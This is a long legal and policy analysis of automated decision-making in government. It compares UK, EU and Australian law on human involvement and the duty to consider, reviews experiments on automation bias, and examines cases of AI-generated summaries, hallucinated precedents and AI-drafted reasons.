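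There is some logic in this, since the safeguards are meant to make up for the lack of a person in the decision. But the guard cannot see what the officer did. The department has to tell the guard about the automated decision only if it accepts that its officer was not meaningfully involved, which few departments will want to do. Other data protection rules, such as those on fairness and accuracy, still apply to a decision that a person makes with a program's help, but together they do not provide the same rights.

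The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found similar problems with AI more generally. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), describes the law as "patchy and confused" and notes that people often don't know that an organisation has used AI in a way that affects them. The committee called for new legislation.

### Australia after the Robodebt inquiry

Australia has no general federal law like Article 22. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, made two recommendations about automation. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) reproduces both. In recommendation 17.1, the commission asked the government to consider legislation to create a consistent legal framework for automation. It said that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear path to review,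 that departmental websites should explain in plain language how the process works, and that independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. In recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated systems.

Neither recommendation requires a person to take part in a decision or reserves any kind of decision for human judgement. Robodebt had removed officers' checks, but its central fault was relying on averaged income, which could not prove a debt. An outside expert who saw the rule would probably have noticed this sooner than an officer told to approve the results.

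The government agreed to consider a framework and the monitoring body. The Attorney-General's Department then ran a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. The department counted 46 Acts that authorise automated decisions, and criticised their inconsistency.

Its consultation paper discusses human judgement more than the recommendations do. It warns that a program exercising a discretion may apply fixed criteria to cases that need individual treatment. It also takes the position that administrative law applies in the same way whether a person or a system decides. That position supports the guard's argument that a deeming provision does not remove the duty to consider representations, although a department's opinion does not bind a court.

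The paper also describes several ways of dividing the work, including one in which a computer recommends a decision and an official signs it after "no significant analysis" of the data. The department suggested that some automation might influence the final decision so much that the decision should carry the same safeguards as a fully automated one. This is close to the reasoning in SCHUFA. A law on those lines would avoid the gap in the UK's rules, but so far it is only an idea in a consultation paper.

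### Rules for drafting, and a bill that goes the other way

While the framework remains unfinished, Parliament continues to pass laws that authorise automation one scheme at a time. Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) tells agencies to seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before they request a provision that would let a system exercise a discretion or make an evaluative judgement. An earlier version of the guidance gives examples, including whether to grant a licence and whether somebody is a "fit and proper person". An agency would therefore need this advice before requesting a provision to automate the decision in the guard's case. But the guidance only covers how agencies prepare bills, and Parliament can still automate the decision.

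In 2026 the government proposed to expand automated decision-making in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disability. Feedbagel's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented expansion of automated government decision-making* quotes the bill's wording, which covers automation that involves "a discretion being exercised", "an evaluative judgement being made" or "a state of mind being formed". In June, while the bill was before Parliament, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) objected that the bill would also wind back many protections that apply when a human decides.

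The phrase about a state of mind matters most to the duty to consider. Many powers depend on an official being satisfied of something, and the older deeming provisions leave it unclear whether a program can meet that condition. The NDIS wording seems designed to remove that doubt. A complaint that nobody had formed a view about a person's needs would then be hard to sustain, because Parliament would have said that a program could form one.

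### The July announcement and Chaney's bill

The government published a list of AI safety priorities on 20 July 2026 (Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026). In *AI Consumer safety priorities*, Rowland, Wells and colleagues promise a framework that would regulate automated decisions in federal agencies more effectively, and the Attorney-General is to lead the work. The ministers mention fair, accurate and transparent decisions but not human judgement, and they set no timetable. An August press report, summarised in Kate Chaney MP's *Chaney dubious about 'devil in the AI detail'* (2026), confirms that they had given no date.

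Chaney, an independent member of the House of Representatives, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. In her statement, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she promises "mandatory human oversight and override for high-risk decisions", along with transparency and a fast right to review. According to a summary by OPAX, a parliamentary tracking site, in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. It would regulate automation that other laws authorise and would not create a new power to automate. Its effect would depend largely on the exceptions, because a law that expressly lets a program exercise a discretion, as the NDIS bill would, might fall within one of them.

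*Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), the policy paper behind the bill, proposes that for high-risk uses a human should be "required to check and permitted to override" the decision. Permission to override would not be enough to help the guard, whose officer may have had full power to reject the recommendation but signed it after fifty seconds. A duty to check would not help either if the officer had no power to override. The paper also counts a decision as automated if an automated process "materially influenced" it, which would cover decisions by officers who work from a recommendation.

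Aged care is an example of a narrow override. The rule had been that nobody could alter the algorithm's classification, and the government agreed to relax it only after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and pressure in the Senate. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) quotes a statement by Chaney that the change applies only to results that are "clearly incorrect". An official who thinks a result is probably too low, but could not call it clearly wrong, may still have to accept it.

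The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. On the day it was introduced, OPAX recorded it as before Parliament, with no votes taken. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), which summarises another press report, says the government is developing its own safeguards and so is unlikely to support the bill. A spokesperson for the Attorney-General said that consultations were continuing, more than eighteen months after the public consultation had closed.

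A smaller reform does have a start date, 10 December 2026, according to Johnson Winter Slattery's *Second tranche of Australian Privacy Act reform*. From then, organisations must disclose certain automated decision-making in their privacy policies and list the types of personal information that may go into automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, used its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) to consult on how the duty should work.

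This should reveal some systems that people don't know about. The press report on Kate Chaney MP's site mentions findings that at least 23 government agencies used automated decision-making and only four explicitly disclosed it on their websites. But a privacy policy is general. The guard might learn from it that the department feeds criminal records into a program, but not how the program rated this conviction or whether an officer read the letter. The government had also agreed to let people request meaningful information about "substantially automated" decisions, but *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), the Attorney-General's Department's August announcement of a draft privacy bill, does not list that right among the main changes.

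### Taking part and considering

The European tests and the Australian duty overlap when an official signs without looking at anything. In other cases they can give opposite answers.

| | Meaningful human involvement | Duty to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did a person have real influence over the outcome? | Did the decision-maker read, identify, understand and evaluate what the Act required? |
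| Material that matters | The data and factors behind the decision, on the ICO's draft | Whatever the Act makes mandatory, even if the program never used it |
| Who has to show it | The organisation, which must be able to demonstrate that it handles data lawfully | The person who challenges the decision |
| Result of failure | In the EU, a prohibited decision unless an exception applies; in the UK, a decision that needs the four safeguards | Usually a decision with no legal force, if the error was material |

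Suppose a well-trained officer spends half an hour on the guard's case. She checks the criminal record, notices that the program counted one conviction twice, corrects the rating and decides it is still high enough to cancel the licence. She could have decided otherwise. But she never opens the guard's letter, because the program does not use letters and her screen shows only what the program used.

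She would probably satisfy the ICO's draft criteria. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement and does not mention whether the manager asked the employee for an explanation. Under an Australian Act that requires the officer to consider the guard's representations, the half-hour she spent would not make the decision valid, because she considered the wrong documents and the letter could realistically have changed her mind.

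Suppose another officer spends half an hour on the decision. He reads all six pages, understands why the guard hit somebody, and thinks about how much that should count, but decides that the high-risk rating outweighs it. Nobody has trained him to use the program, and he does not know what the rating measures. An Australian court would probably find that he had considered the letter, because the weight he gave it was up to him. Under the ICO's draft, he lacks the training that meaningful involvement calls for, so the department might have to treat the decision as solely automated.

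A British court might not go that far, because the criteria are only a draft and Article 22A does not mention training. The guard could also rely on the ordinary English duty to inquire, which data protection law does not replace. In Australia, the second officer would have breached a new duty to check automated outputs only if checking included finding out what the rating meant. The first officer would have breached it only if it also required her to look beyond the program's data to the letter.

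## 2022 to 2026: experiments on whether officials check what a system tells them

The Australian duty and the European tests both rest on the assumption that a person who looks at a program's output can judge it independently. Researchers first found reasons to doubt this in aviation and health care, where people have long worked with automated aids. The main problem, which they call automation bias, is following an automated output despite contrary evidence, or not looking for such evidence. Another is selective adherence, which is following an output when it fits what one already believes about the person it concerns.

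An officer with automation bias might cancel the guard's licence without opening the letter, and the guard could then complain that the officer failed to consider it. An officer prone to selective adherence might read every page, but trust a high-risk rating more readily when the guard has a foreign surname. A complaint of bias or of an irrelevant consideration would fit that case better.

### A low score and a good report

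Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested for both problems in three Dutch experiments. Participants acted as members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from one to ten that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that an algorithm had produced the scores, and told the others that consultants had. They told everyone that the scores were 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide whether to rely on the score or the assessment.

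Most of them believed the written assessment. The table gives the share who followed the score and let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among the citizens could easily be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow a score from the algorithm than one from the consultants, but they took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed both kinds of score about equally often.

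To test for selective adherence, the researchers sometimes gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname. In the second experiment, participants of Dutch descent dismissed her in 12.3 per cent of cases, against 8.6 per cent when her name was Dutch. The evidence is fairly weak because the difference is statistically significant only on the more lenient of the two usual tests. The difference was no greater when the score came from an algorithm. The civil servants were less likely to dismiss the teacher when she had a Moroccan name, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute to greater awareness of discrimination after the scandal.

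These results are reassuring about officials who have the contrary evidence in front of them. Every participant saw that evidence in the same small table as the score. The officer in the guard's case would have to open a letter and read six pages to find it, and the experiments did not test whether people search for evidence that is not already in front of them.

### Policies that depend on a human check

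Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared research of this kind with 41 policies from around the world. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that the official keeps discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green concludes that the vast majority of the evidence is against all three approaches, because people cannot reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong.

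Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The trial judges in *Bridges* had thought that having officers check matches might serve as a fail-safe. American judges, by contrast, often reject an algorithm's recommendations, but mostly to detain people it recommended releasing. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, also reports frequent overrides, though judges followed one risk tool 70 per cent of the time. Officials' freedom to disagree with a program is therefore a weak safeguard unless they disagree in the right cases.

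Green thinks the policies also do harm, because they make agencies feel safe adopting bad tools and let them blame junior staff for the errors. Green would instead require an agency to publish its reasons for using an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed human check works, and to get approval after public review.

The proposal is sensible, but the evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Green mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff in one American county overrode many of a tool's errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent where experts did something close to their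 real work.

### Wrong answers for benefits caseworkers

Language models give advice in fluent sentences, which may be harder to question than a score. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps but do not decide the applications. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 had no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so that they were right 53 per cent of the time for some caseworkers and always right for others.

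The suggestions raised average accuracy from 49 to 70 per cent, but wrong ones lowered it. On the questions the researchers used to measure this, caseworkers without help were right 38 per cent of the time, and a wrong suggestion cut that by 18 percentage points. On easy questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds, so many caseworkers must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right. Caseworkers also rejected a good deal of correct advice. Even with a chatbot that never made a mistake, they got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right.

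Both kinds of error probably arose because the caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04). Years of experience made little difference.

The time participants took also did not reveal their reliance on the chatbot. The median was 37 seconds a question with suggestions and 38 without. A court could not have told the two groups apart from those times alone, although a very short time can still show that an official did not read a long file.

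Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so they could check a suggestion only against what they remembered. About half the questions resembled the caseworkers' daily work, and 37 per cent of the caseworkers failed an attention check. An officer who has the file open and time to use it is better placed to check a suggestion.

It is less clear whether more accurate systems make people less careful. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an earlier paper by Dell'Acqua, argues that they do, because a person who expects the program to be right has less reason to pay attention. The caseworkers, however, agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often. But 45 questions may be too few for anyone to learn whether their chatbot is good, and an officer who has seen a program get 1,000 cases right may well stop checking.

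### Recommendations with the evidence attached

In a study of American court files, people could check the software's advice against the documents. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person does not respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a contest. Court staff in Los Angeles first have to check more than a dozen legal requirements, and spend about four minutes on each case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4 per cent had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. Because officials also make mistakes without software, a fair test compares those who use a program with those who do not.

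The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases to review, with up to ten minutes per case. One group had only the documents, while the other also saw a language model's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the file and a way to view the original page. The students with the model were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 25.9 per cent less time. They gained most where they would otherwise have had to search many pages for a date or an amount.

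Students who had the model's advice caught most of its mistakes. They accepted some that students working alone had avoided, but the model's good advice helped them more than these mistakes hurt them.

This is the most encouraging of the experiments, but it has limits that matter for officials. The students had more than twice as much time as the court's staff, and a checklist that the court does not normally use. Worledge and colleagues designed the quotations to make checking easier, but no group saw recommendations without them, so the results do not show how much the quotations contributed. The requirements were also mostly factual, such as whether a document proves the date of the last payment. A program can point to the page with that date, but no page in the guard's file states whether the guard is still a "fit and proper person".

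### What might make people check

Warning people about a program's faults does not seem to be enough to make them follow its advice less often. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some received advice from a program that took gender and nationality into account, and the researchers warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Others received advice from a program that ignored both. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicants performed, so some may have noticed the bias and followed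 the advice anyway. In later interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when a correction took extra work. A department that lets officers accept a recommendation with one click, but makes them write a paragraph to reject it, is therefore discouraging them from correcting the system.

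One possible remedy is to make officers record their own view before they see the recommendation. Researchers call devices that force people to think first "cognitive forcing functions". *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) cites a 2021 paper, *To trust or to think*, whose title states that these functions can reduce overreliance on AI. In the guard's case, the officer would read the letter and note a provisional view before the rating appeared. Even if this changed few results, the department would have a record of what the officer thought before seeing the rating.

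Another option is to make officers give reasons for agreeing with the system as well as for disagreeing, so that both take the same effort. None of these experiments tested that, and an officer could get around it by asking a language model to write the reasons.

Training has better support, from the largest study of public officials at work. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first received a legal chatbot and training in how to use it, the second received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Training in the chatbot quadrupled its use compared with the general course. It also moved judges away from open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is hard to spot, and towards tasks such as improving a text.

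A district with a typical share of judges in the fully trained group resolved 6.3 per cent more cases, and the rate of appeals fell slightly. Mehmood and colleagues measured quality by appeals and the writing in the judgments. Neither measure shows whether judges noticed when the chatbot was wrong, and a losing party may have many reasons not to appeal.

### What an experiment can prove in court

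If the guard's lawyers offered the caseworker study as evidence that the officer had simply followed the program, it would show that trained people often accept wrong advice. But the guard has to prove what this officer did. In the study, about 62 of every 100 answers to the questions concerned were wrong without help, and about 80 were wrong after a wrong suggestion. Most of those 80 would probably have been wrong anyway, and the results don't identify the 18 or so that the chatbot caused.

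A court would also ask how closely the experiment resembled the officer's work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on how people rely on AI, found that about a third of the studies had only simulated the AI, and criticised the use of lay participants in tasks that mean little to them. Most experiments last a few hours at most, but habits can change over months. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles.

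The research could still help the guard in a limited way. If the department argued that no trained officer would have missed an obvious error in the recommendation, an expert could explain that trained people often miss such errors. But a log showing that the officer never opened the letter would be much stronger evidence, because it concerns this decision.

Experiments are more useful when the complaint is about how the department set up the process. In England, a guard could argue that a department relying on officers to catch the program's mistakes should have checked, under the duty to inquire, whether they did. The department could test this by adding recommendations it knows are wrong to a batch of closed cases and counting how many its officers approve. If they approved 18 out of 20, the department would struggle to justify treating their approval as a safeguard.

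## 2023 to 2026: applying the test to scores, AI summaries and AI-drafted reasons

No Australian court appears to have ruled that an official failed to consider something because they relied on AI. Kyrou (2026), a judge and president of the Administrative Review Tribunal, told Canadian judges in June 2026 that he knew of no case in which anyone had criticised an Australian judge or tribunal member for using AI to make a decision. His remark did not cover departmental officials. An American court dealt with an agency's use of language models in the *Learned Societies* case. Ascher, in *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*, reads the case as a warning against outsourcing regulatory decisions to these models. The closest Australian case came three months after Kyrou's speech and concerned a parole board in Tasmania.

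### Precedents that did not exist

A jury convicted Susan Neill-Fraser in 2010 of murdering her partner. She has always said she is innocent, and she left prison on parole in October 2022. According to The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser*, the Parole Board of Tasmania added a condition in 2024 barring her from telling any media outlet that she was innocent or wrongly convicted. She challenged the condition in court in April 2025. The next month the board replaced it with a wider ban that covered social media, podcasts and statements made through other people.

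The board had relied on a "rationale document" by its secretary, which cited court cases that supposedly supported the condition and examples of similar conditions elsewhere. The Queenslander's *Murderer's 'gag order' lifted after AI error discovered* (2026) reports that the cases did not exist and that the court heard the examples were "AI hallucinations", false material produced by a language model. SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026) recounts that her lawyers raised this with the court in August 2026. The board withdrew the condition on 25 August.

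On 15 September Justice Estcourt declared the conditions invalid because the board had denied Neill-Fraser procedural fairness and because the conditions were legally unreasonable and uncertain. The state conceded all of this, so the judge did not have to resolve an argument about AI. The reported grounds did not include failure to consider, which is unsurprising because the law did not oblige the board to weigh an invented precedent. Neill-Fraser might have complained that the board overlooked her side of the argument, but someone denied a fair hearing may have made no representations to overlook.

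The case is more useful to later applicants as an example of proof. The cited decisions could not be found, so the citations are strong evidence that nobody on the board's side looked for them. An accurate citation would not show whether anyone had checked it. But a false citation proves only that the official did not check that citation, and the official may have read the rest of the file carefully.

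Tasmania has since commissioned the consulting firm KordaMentha to review its Parole Board. *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the firm will examine any instances of unreliable AI-generated material before the board, and how the board analyses the information it receives. The firm may not decide whether any individual broke a legal duty.

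### A score that officers always follow

If officers routinely follow a program's risk score, the security guard's strongest ground is usually fettering, the complaint that the department has turned the score into a fixed rule. A guard who never sent a letter can also use this ground. If the guard did send one and the officer never opened it, failure to consider is easier to prove, and the guard should argue both grounds. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, notes that British and Australian law allow a fettering challenge to an official who relies too much on technology, while American law has no equivalent doctrine. Pasquale takes the point from *Combatting the Code*, a book by the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng.

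The guard needs evidence about the practice as well as about the one decision. Suppose the court orders the department to produce a year of records for the officer who signed after fifty seconds. The figures are invented:

| Cases the program rated high risk | Guard sent a letter | No letter |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 100 | 300 |
| Licences cancelled | 99 | 297 |
| Median time before signing | 50 seconds | 48 seconds |

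The officer followed the program in 99 per cent of cases, but the comparison between the columns is more damaging. The letters made no difference to the result and almost none to the time the officer took. An officer who read the letters and found them all unconvincing would have cancelled just as many licences, but would have taken longer over the cases with letters.

The department's best defence is that the officer treated the score as a starting point and was willing to depart from it. The department could support this with instructions to officers to treat scores that way, and with cases like the guard's in which officers departed from the score. Evidence that officers can override a score is much weaker if they never do.

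Similar outcomes can also have an innocent cause. The law firm Torkin Manes describes a Canadian challenge to Chinook, the program that arranges visa files, by an applicant whose relatives had received largely the same decision. The court found that the decisions were similar because the applicants had all relied on the same supporting documents, and it would have been more worried if the reasons had differed. It dismissed her other complaints about the software as speculation without "clear evidence". An Australian court would probably respond the same way to an applicant whose only evidence is a high rate of agreement.

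### A summary that no colleague wrote

An officer who reads an AI summary instead of the file is in much the same position as the minister in *McQueen*, except that no official prepared the summary. The guard's best ground is failure to consider something essential that the summary left out. To prove it, the guard needs the letter, the exact summary the officer saw, and evidence that the officer did not open the original. The guard wrote the letter, so can see what is missing faster than anyone else. The department will answer that the summary was accurate and contained the essential content, which is all *McQueen* requires, and that the guard is complaining about tone.

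That defence works only if *McQueen* covers software. The High Court started from Justice Brennan's account of departments, under which the minister is taken to know what officials know. Using software doesn't change what material was before the minister, because a letter stays in the department's records after a program has summarised it. But Brennan also assumed that a minister learns what is in the letter from officials who have analysed it. If a program condenses six pages and the officer reads only the summary, the department holds the letter but no official knows its full contents.

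The guard would argue that a department cannot pass on knowledge that none of its staff have. The department would reply that the High Court judged the summary in *McQueen* by its contents and did not ask how its author had prepared it. The department probably has the stronger argument, since a court would find it hard to explain why an accurate summary is unlawful if a program wrote it instead of a junior official.

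However, the reply applies only to a summary that is accurate and sufficiently complete. It does not cover a summary that also rates the guard's explanation as unpersuasive, because an officer who adopts that rating is adopting someone else's evaluation, which *Tickner* did not allow even from a human adviser. The reply is also weaker for an ordinary officer than for a minister, because *McQueen* did not settle how far delegates may work from summaries.

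*McQueen* does not require a second person to check the summary, and an unchecked summary that happens to be right would seem to meet the court's conditions. The department takes the risk that it is wrong. A check reduces that risk only if the checker compares the summary with the original, because someone who reads only the summary cannot see what it omits.

The Administrative Review Tribunal's practice direction of 20 August 2026 prohibits people involved in its proceedings from relying only on a generative AI tool to verify that tool's output (Administrative Review Tribunal, 2026). A department must comply when it is a party before the Tribunal. But the direction governs material provided to the Tribunal, not what the department showed its own delegate for the original decision.

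### The Home Office's asylum tools

The largest public example of officials working from AI summaries is in the United Kingdom. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a 12 October 2026 report by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, describes two tools that the Home Office uses in asylum cases. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the claimant's country, in the style of a chatbot. Both use OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to generate new text rather than only retrieving existing passages, so they can omit facts or present them differently.

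The search tool was available to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025, and the summarisation tool to all caseworkers from April 2026. The Home Office had published an evaluation of its pilot a year earlier. Nine per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or missing information, and the evaluators removed them from the pilot. Twenty-three per cent of the caseworkers were not fully confident in the summaries, and 5 per cent were not confident that the search tool was accurate.

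People running a pilot can remove bad summaries because they are looking for them, but in live use a bad summary goes to the caseworker unless someone checks it first. Open Rights Group found that specialist staff had checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July 2026, and that these samples had a higher error rate than the pilot. Nobody routinely checked the search tool's text. The Home Office did not tell claimants that AI had summarised their cases, and it had no plans for an independent audit. Open Rights Group also writes that the summaries have no quality assurance, which slightly overstates the problem if specialists sampled some of them, but nearly all went unchecked.

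Its findings come from ministers' answers to written questions, two ministerial letters and six responses to freedom of information requests, so they rest largely on what the government disclosed. However, Open Rights Group is campaigning against the tools and chose what to emphasise. The ministers replied in June and August 2026, but the Home Office refused to disclose key information about staff training, the tools' prompts and how it tests the tools. Open Rights Group complains that some of the replies contradicted each other.

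A legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group and published in March 2026 concluded that the Home Office was probably acting unlawfully by not following the government's own AI guidance and its wider legal obligations. It also identified a possible breach of data protection law if claimants cannot correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data. No court has ruled on these arguments.

### What a failed summary proves

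A summary "failed" in the pilot if it was inaccurate or incomplete. That definition could cover both a misspelt village name and a missing account of torture, which have very different legal effects.

Suppose a claimant told the interviewer that soldiers had detained him twice, and that the second time they asked for him by name. The summary mentions only one detention, at a checkpoint. It omits the evidence that he was persecuted rather than unlucky, so a caseworker who read only the summary has not considered the claim he made. If the caseworker also read the transcript and noticed the second detention, the faulty summary did no harm.

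The next table follows 1,000 summaries through to the decisions. Only the 9 per cent figure comes from the pilot, and the later figures are invented. The last column applies the Australian tests, since some of these steps would be framed differently in English law.

| | Number | Why the others drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries produced | 1,000 | |
| Inaccurate or incomplete | 90 | The other 910 are sound |
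| Missing something essential | 30 | Minor slips do not amount to a failure to consider |
| Caseworker did not read the transcript | 12 | The others learned the missing fact from the original |
| Claim refused | 8 | Successful claimants have nothing to challenge |
| Result could realistically have been different | 6 | The error was not material in the other two |

On these assumptions, a failure rate of 9 per cent produces six unlawful refusals in 1,000 cases. The real proportion could be much higher or lower, depending mainly on how often caseworkers still read transcripts. Six is a serious number because a mistake may send somebody back to the people who detained them. The rate does not show which six refusals are unlawful, so each of those claimants would have to compare their summary with their interview, and a claimant who does not know that the summary exists is unlikely to ask for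 it. A check of 0.3 per cent of the summaries would cover three, and would have less than a 2 per cent chance of including any of the six.

The failure rate is better evidence against the system than against any one decision. Under the English duty to inquire, claimants could ask whether a reasonable department that knew about the pilot's results would have given the tool to every caseworker with so little checking. The Home Office's best answer would be that it tested the tool and sampled its live output. Even a small percentage of a very large number of outputs can give a decent estimate of how often the tool goes wrong. But such sampling corrects almost none of the errors, and the Home Office would have to explain what it did once the samples turned out worse than the pilot.

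### Reasons that the official only signed

When a program drafts the reasons for a decision, the strongest complaint is that the official merely signed them without doing the job the Act required. Courts have been receptive to similar complaints about copying. Neilson (2025), in *AAT member criticised for significant cut and paste in immigration matter*, reports that a tribunal member upheld the cancellation of a student's visa in reasons that largely reproduced the submissions of the minister's delegate. Judge Gostencnik had no doubt that the tribunal had "failed to bring its own independent mind to the review".

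In a later case, parts of a tribunal member's decision about a New Zealand woman's visa were identical or nearly identical to a decision the same member had made two months earlier, according to QLS Proctor's *Copy and paste decision shows a significant degree of carelessness* (2026). In July 2026 Justice Abraham of the Federal Court gave the woman extra time to seek review, and thought the member's reasons showed at least "inattention to detail and the task at hand".

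In both cases somebody could compare two documents and see the same sentences, as the judges did in *LVR*. A language model writes new sentences each time, so an applicant who suspects an AI draft may have no earlier text to compare. The useful evidence is instead the official's instruction to the program, the first draft and the signed version, with the time of each. Sometimes a mistake can also be evidence. Pasquale mentions two American federal judges whose staff used generative AI to draft orders that attributed false quotations to defendants and referred to people who were not in the case. If the guard's reasons included a fact that was not in the guard's file, that would suggest that the officer did not check the draft against the file.

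The department's best defence is that ministers may lawfully adopt reasons written by their staff, and an officer could do the same with a program's draft. The strength of this defence depends on the order of events. If the officer read the letter, decided to cancel the licence, noted why, and then asked the program to turn the notes into paragraphs, the program's role was largely clerical. But if the program received the file, recommended cancellation and wrote the justification before the officer had opened the letter, the reasons are poor evidence of what the officer thought.

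A generated draft may still satisfy the separate duty to give reasons. *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, an article on administrative decisions, sets out when public bodies can meet that duty with text from a language model, and stresses that officials must be able to oversee the system effectively. The guard could receive clear and complete generated reasons and still have a good case that the officer considered nothing.

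### Nevada's five-minute rulings

The US state of Nevada planned to use AI in this way for appeals about unemployment benefits. According to press reports that Pasquale quotes, a Google tool would receive the hearing transcript and documents in evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim and supply its own analysis. At least one official, called a referee, would review each recommendation. The referee would sign and issue the ruling or, if they disagreed with it, revise it, in which case the state employment department would investigate the discrepancy. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

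People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a 40-minute hearing produces a transcript of about 6,000 words. A referee who reads 250 words a minute would need 24 minutes to read it. In five minutes, the referee could read about a fifth of it and would have no time left for the documents or the draft ruling. If the referee had conducted the hearing and remembered it, five minutes might be enough to check a short draft. An Australian court would take that knowledge into account, as the judges in *Carrascalao* accepted in principle.

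The plan also makes it easier for a referee to agree than to make a correction, because signing ends the matter and a correction leads to an investigation. The investigations could help find faults in the tool, but a referee with many appeals has a reason to avoid them.

Critics of the plan worried about how courts would review the rulings. A Nevada district court reviewing a ruling cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. Pasquale takes the concern to be mainly about disputed facts and whether witnesses were truthful, on which courts tend to defer. They are supposed to defer because the referee weighed the evidence. If a program weighed it and the referee only signed the ruling, the court might be deferring to a judgment that no official had made.

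### Whether an official can delegate the thinking

Pasquale uses Nevada to argue that the law should often require human reasoners as well as reasons. The exceptions are simple, minor decisions, which Pasquale thinks are relatively rare. For example, nobody needs a person to explain a fine when a video shows the driver going through a red light, and a computer can issue a fishing licence if the applicant can appeal to a human.

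Pasquale gives two answers to defenders who might compare AI drafting to a clerk preparing a memo for a judge. First, a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has experienced, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text and cannot grasp what a refusal would mean to the person who receives it. Second, the comparison does not matter, because under *Tickner* the decision-maker had to understand and evaluate the representations personally, whoever prepared the memo. Justice Kiefel also required the minister to appreciate who was making them, and Pasquale thinks a program could only simulate that appreciation.

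The second answer is stronger because it does not depend on what language models can do. Even if a program understood the guard's letter better than any officer in the department, the Act would still give the decision to the department's head and delegates, and the program is neither. A court could decide the case on that basis without deciding whether machines can think.

However, Pasquale relies on Kiefel's objection to a "mere summary" and does not discuss *McQueen*, under which a minister may usually learn the facts from a summary but must still evaluate them. Pasquale's practical position is close to this. Pasquale thinks it would be "overly controlling" to make a minister read all 700 pages in a case like *Carrascalao*, but that the minister should personally consider the core arguments that could decide it.

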